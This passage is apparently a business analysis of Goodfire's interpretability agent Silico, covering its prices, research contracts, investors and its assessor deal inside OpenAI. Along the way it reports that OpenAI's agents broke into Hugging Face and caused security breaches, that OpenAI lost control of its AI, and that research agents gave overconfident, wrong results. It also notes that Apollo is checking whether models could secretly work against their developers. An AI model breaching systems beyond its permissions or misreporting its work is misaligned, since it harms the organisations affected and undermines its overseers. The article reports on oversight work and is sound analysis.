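The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, compared the price with an estimate that AI costs about 3% as much as a person doing the same work. At that ratio, $1,000 of Silico would replace roughly $33,000 of a researcher's time each month. This holds only if the estimate applies to interpretability research and the customer no longer needs the researcher. Balsam argued that skilled people get more out of agents than unskilled people, so a company may have to pay for both Silico and a researcher.

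Goodfire's best evidence comes from a one-day internal hackathon. Balsam said his staff used Silico to build leading classifiers for biological risk in protein models and an audio model that was the best for its size. He said they had also, on several occasions, removed half the parameters from biology and robotics models without making them perform worse. These results are impressive for so little time, but they are the seller's own account and some are in narrow fields. The users were also among the most experienced interpretability researchers. A less experienced customer might not ask such good questions or notice when the agent had made a mistake.

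Mistakes by research agents are a problem. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, outside investigators had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, who found that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. In their report, the investigators also rated the agents' judgement and reliability well below those of human researchers. They weren't testing Silico, and Goodfire has tried to address the problem of mistakes by making results easy to check. But checking takes time, and if a debugging agent confidently blames the wrong training data, the customer could waste a retraining run.

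Cameron Berg, an outside user, used Silico to study whether models can observe their own internal states, by adding a concept to a model's activations and asking the model about it. Berg reported that the models apparently couldn't tell whether anyone had added a concept, but could accurately name it. Among other customers, Baseten is using Silico to reduce the memory a model needs for long conversations, and Prime Intellect, which builds tools for training models, is using it to automate post-training. Both are useful engineering projects, but neither is mainly an attempt to explain why a model misbehaves.

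### Contracts with researchers attached

As part of its larger deals, Goodfire sends researchers to work with enterprise customers. Labenz referred to seven-figure deals with huge companies, and Balsam didn't dispute this. Balsam said Goodfire would continue to send researchers because its staff were the most skilled people in the world at this kind of research.

If the seven-figure description is right, one contract is worth at least $1 million, about what 83 seats bring in per year at $12,000 each. At Labenz's rate, $1 million would also pay for two and a half researchers for a year. These contracts can therefore reasonably be seen as hiring a small expert team that brings its own software.

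Ember, the steering API that Goodfire withdrew, could never have earned this much from an ordinary customer. Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of private companies, gives its prices as $0.35 per million tokens for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and $1.90 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Each organisation could process at most 50,000 tokens a minute. A customer who ran the larger model at that limit day and night would have paid

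50,000 × 60 × 24 × 365 × $1.90 / 1,000,000 ≈ $50,000 a year

Goodfire would have needed 20 such customers to match a single contract worth $1 million. It could have raised the limit for large customers, but few companies would want to steer a chatbot 24 hours a day. Goodfire's change of direction looks sensible given these numbers, though they don't prove why it happened.

Several of its best-known partners work in science:

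| Partner | What Goodfire worked on |
|---|---|
| Arc Institute, a non-profit research institute | Finding biological concepts in Evo 2, a model trained on DNA |
| Prima Mente, which builds models of the epigenome (chemical marks that affect how genes work) | Working out how a model detects Alzheimer's disease |
| Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group | Interpreting genomic and medical models |
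| Radical AI, a materials company | Using interpretability in materials research |
| Microsoft | Not specified |

(Rakuten, Apollo Research and Haize Labs were earlier partners, and Rakuten's filter for personal data is the best-documented commercial result.)

Goodfire hasn't disclosed what any of the organizations it works with paid. It often calls them partners or collaborators, and some may have contributed data, publicity or staff time instead of money. A non-profit like the Arc Institute could easily share a research project with Goodfire without being a paying customer.

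### Why scientists might pay for an explanation

A biologist often wants the explanation as well as a working probe, because it might reveal something new about cells or diseases. Prompting a model trained on DNA can't provide that explanation, because the model only produces more DNA.

Goodfire trained an SAE on one layer of Evo 2 and compared the features with known parts of genomes. Some features marked the boundaries between the parts of a gene that cells keep when they make a protein and the parts they cut out. Others marked DNA that viruses had left behind in bacteria. Most of the features Goodfire checked matched their biological concepts well, according to Contrary Research. Balsam also said that Goodfire had recovered the tree of life from the model, meaning that the model's activations reflect how species are related.

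These findings are good evidence that Evo 2 learned real biology, but biologists already knew about gene boundaries and the tree of life. A drug company would pay much more for something it didn't know. In the funding announcement reprinted in SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025), Arc Institute co-founder Patrick Hsu said Goodfire's tools had helped extract new biological concepts from the model, but he didn't name any.

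The Alzheimer's work is closer to a discovery. Goodfire examined how Prima Mente's model made its predictions and identified a new class of biomarkers (measurable signs of disease). Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. A biomarker becomes useful to doctors only after it works on new groups of patients, and many promising ones fail. But an identified biomarker is still more valuable than a classifier alone, because researchers can study it in the laboratory and perhaps test for it without the model.

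The idea goes back to a paper co-authored by Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, that extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program, and taught them to a grandmaster. In chess, researchers can quickly test whether a concept is useful by checking whether the student plays better moves. In medicine the test may take years, so research contracts could bring in money long before anyone knows whether the discoveries are useful.

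Goodfire also says it works with the Mayo Clinic to help doctors decide whether to trust a medical model's predictions. Balsam said many clinical uses were blocked because nobody could connect what the models had learned to the real world. A hospital might pay for such an explanation even if it contained no new biology.

### More than $200 million from investors

Goodfire's funding has grown much faster than the public evidence of sales:

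| Date | Amount | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $7 million | Investment led by Lightspeed Venture Partners |
| April 2025 | $50 million | Investment led by Menlo Ventures |
| February 2026 | $150 million | Investment led by B Capital, at a $1.25 billion valuation |
| Summer 2026 | Over $5 billion | OpenAI's proposal to buy the company, which came to nothing |
| From August 2026 | $1,000 per seat per month | Price of Silico, number of subscribers not public |
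| Various | Reportedly $1 million or more each | Research contracts, number and total not public |

The three investments total $207 million. This is a lot for the field, since Contrary Research lists $8 million for Tilde, another company founded in 2024 to apply interpretability. But this money is not revenue, and neither is the valuation, which depends on the share price investors paid.

Suppose the investors want yearly sales of at least a twentieth of the valuation, or $62.5 million. That would take about 5,200 Silico seats or 63 contracts worth $1 million each. It is hard to imagine 5,200 people needing an interpretability agent today, and 63 contracts would be a lot for a company that said in February that it works "deeply and selectively" with its partners. The investors are probably betting that many more companies will train their own models and want help with them.

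Investors' earlier expectations have already proved wrong in one respect. When Goodfire announced the $50 million round, which was partly meant to fund Ember, it was still developing Ember as its main platform. Ten months later it withdrew Ember's API, in the same month that it raised three times as much. Investors evidently cared more about the team and the research than about Ember.

Anthropic took part in Goodfire's 2025 round, and its chief executive, Amodei, called mechanistic interpretability one of the best bets for making AI systems understandable and steerable. The Information later reported that Anthropic had invested $1 million, or 2% of the round. It was the company's first direct investment in another startup, so Anthropic's name was probably worth more to Goodfire than the money.

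### OpenAI's attempt to buy the company

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was investigating why its agents had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times then, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 summarized that report in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, writing that a senior OpenAI manager had suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or working with it in some other way.

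The price would have been more than four times the February valuation. Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers. That seems reasonable, because Google or Anthropic would be reluctant to let an OpenAI subsidiary examine an unreleased model, and Silico depended on access to Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's.

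The proposal is good evidence that OpenAI wanted something Goodfire had, but it is less clear whether OpenAI wanted to hire the people, own the research, use the software, or do all three. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, the former OpenAI researcher who argues that neural networks are already legible. If that disputed claim is correct, his methods could make it much easier to find the causes of bad behaviour.

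So the $5 billion can't be used to estimate what debugging tools earn. A buyer with OpenAI's problems might pay that much for a small chance of preventing another serious breach, or to get a group of scarce researchers at once. Since the deal never happened, nobody knows whether OpenAI would have paid the full price after examining Goodfire's accounts.

### Goodfire's researchers inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Goodfire and three other organisations to assess its models from inside the company. The others were Apollo Research, Transluce and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. OpenAI said the assessments supported its commitments under an accord with the White House. That same week, California sued OpenAI over what the state described as a series of incidents in which the company lost control of its AI.

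Unlike the others, Goodfire will use its platform to watch training runs from the inside, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and help improve alignment. IT之家 describes the focus as "model forensics", which means examining a model's internal computations to find problems that ordinary monitoring may have missed. This is the same kind of debugging as in the previous section, but on a frontier lab's unreleased models while they are still in training.

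OpenAI said that assessors could get access to model checkpoints (saved copies from different stages of training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and the staff responsible for the work. Access depends on each assessor's task, so Goodfire may not get all of this. Goodfire said it would have "deep access" to OpenAI's internal models and systems, including signals from inside the training process. Mother Jones called Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four.

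Goodfire and OpenAI have not disclosed any payment. Goodfire may be earning a large fee, or may have accepted a small one, or none, in return for access to models that few outsiders examine. Working at this scale would help it improve its platform and win other customers. The agreement shows demand for internal debugging from one of the largest AI companies, but we can't count it as revenue without knowing whether OpenAI pays.

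### Supplier and assessor

OpenAI's researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's findings and will use them to make the models safer. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns as the work goes on. The blogger Zvi welcomed the extra interpretability work but thought it looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

Apollo Research has clearer terms than Goodfire. It will spend four months checking whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't demand a cut just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also tell readers how any cuts affect its conclusions. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that all four assessors can publish after OpenAI has removed confidential information.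 For Goodfire, there doesn't seem to be a public commitment to a particular report or a public rule protecting unfavourable findings.

Critics also object to the whole programme. In September, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and some can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for earlier outside investigators and later lost his job there, contrasted real auditors with people hired to do a specific job. His dispute with OpenAI gives him a reason to be critical, but he also knows how these investigations work. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

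Goodfire's role as a supplier does little harm in debugging, because an engineer with a faulty training run wants to know what went wrong. OpenAI would gain nothing by discouraging Goodfire from reporting the fault. Narrow access is a problem mainly if it hides the cause. For instance, if a reward in the training code caused the behaviour, Goodfire might be able to tell from activations alone that the behaviour was growing, but not why.

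It is much harder for a supplier to reassure the public. Goodfire may want OpenAI to extend the agreement or buy more of its services, and OpenAI recently discussed buying Goodfire. Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, owns a small stake in Goodfire. Goodfire also has an interest in finding that interpretability was useful, whatever it finds about the model. If it helps repair a training run, any later assessment of that model's alignment would partly assess Goodfire's own work.

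None of this makes Goodfire's findings false. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the four as independent evaluators, but that label poorly fits Goodfire's job of debugging for OpenAI's researchers. It would help if OpenAI and Goodfire published the fee and gave Goodfire the same right as Apollo to report bad news. Someone else could then assess the models Goodfire helped repair.

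### Understanding, labour and computing

When Labenz asked what Silico offers that a general coding agent doesn't, Balsam listed four advantages. Silico has infrastructure for training and studying models with more than a trillion parameters. Its instructions, which Goodfire's researchers wrote by hand, give it better "research taste", so it chooses better questions and experiments. Its interface lets people trace each result, and it can stay on course during long projects.

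Only part of what Silico offers is an understanding of models. The infrastructure is valuable because it is hard to build, and it would be just as useful for fitting an ordinary probe. The interface and the agent's ability to work for days would help with almost any research. The research taste depends more on what Goodfire has learned about how models work, but it is also a way of selling skilled labour. A researcher writes down once how to investigate a problem, and the agent can then follow those instructions for every customer.

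Silico may be hard to protect from competition. In a research experiment that didn't involve Silico, GPT-6 Astra repaired a small model that kept repeating itself. A company could give a general agent open-source interpretability tools and a few published papers, and ask it to do the same. Balsam said users consistently prefer Silico's research taste, but he also hoped to find ways to quantify the difference better. A fair test would give Silico and a general agent the same broken models, whose faults had causes the testers already knew, and record how often each agent found the cause and how much it spent. Without such a test, a buyer has little evidence that Silico's instructions are worth paying extra for.

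Goodfire's position is stronger with very large models, since a general agent can't help much if its owner can't collect activations from a trillion-parameter model. It is also stronger on difficult, unfamiliar problems, for which customers still seem to want its researchers in person. Balsam expects that demand to last because better agents need people with even better judgement to direct them. If he is right, Silico could bring in customers for the research contracts. If agents improve faster than he expects, customers will need fewer of Goodfire's researchers, and the company will have to earn much more from the software.
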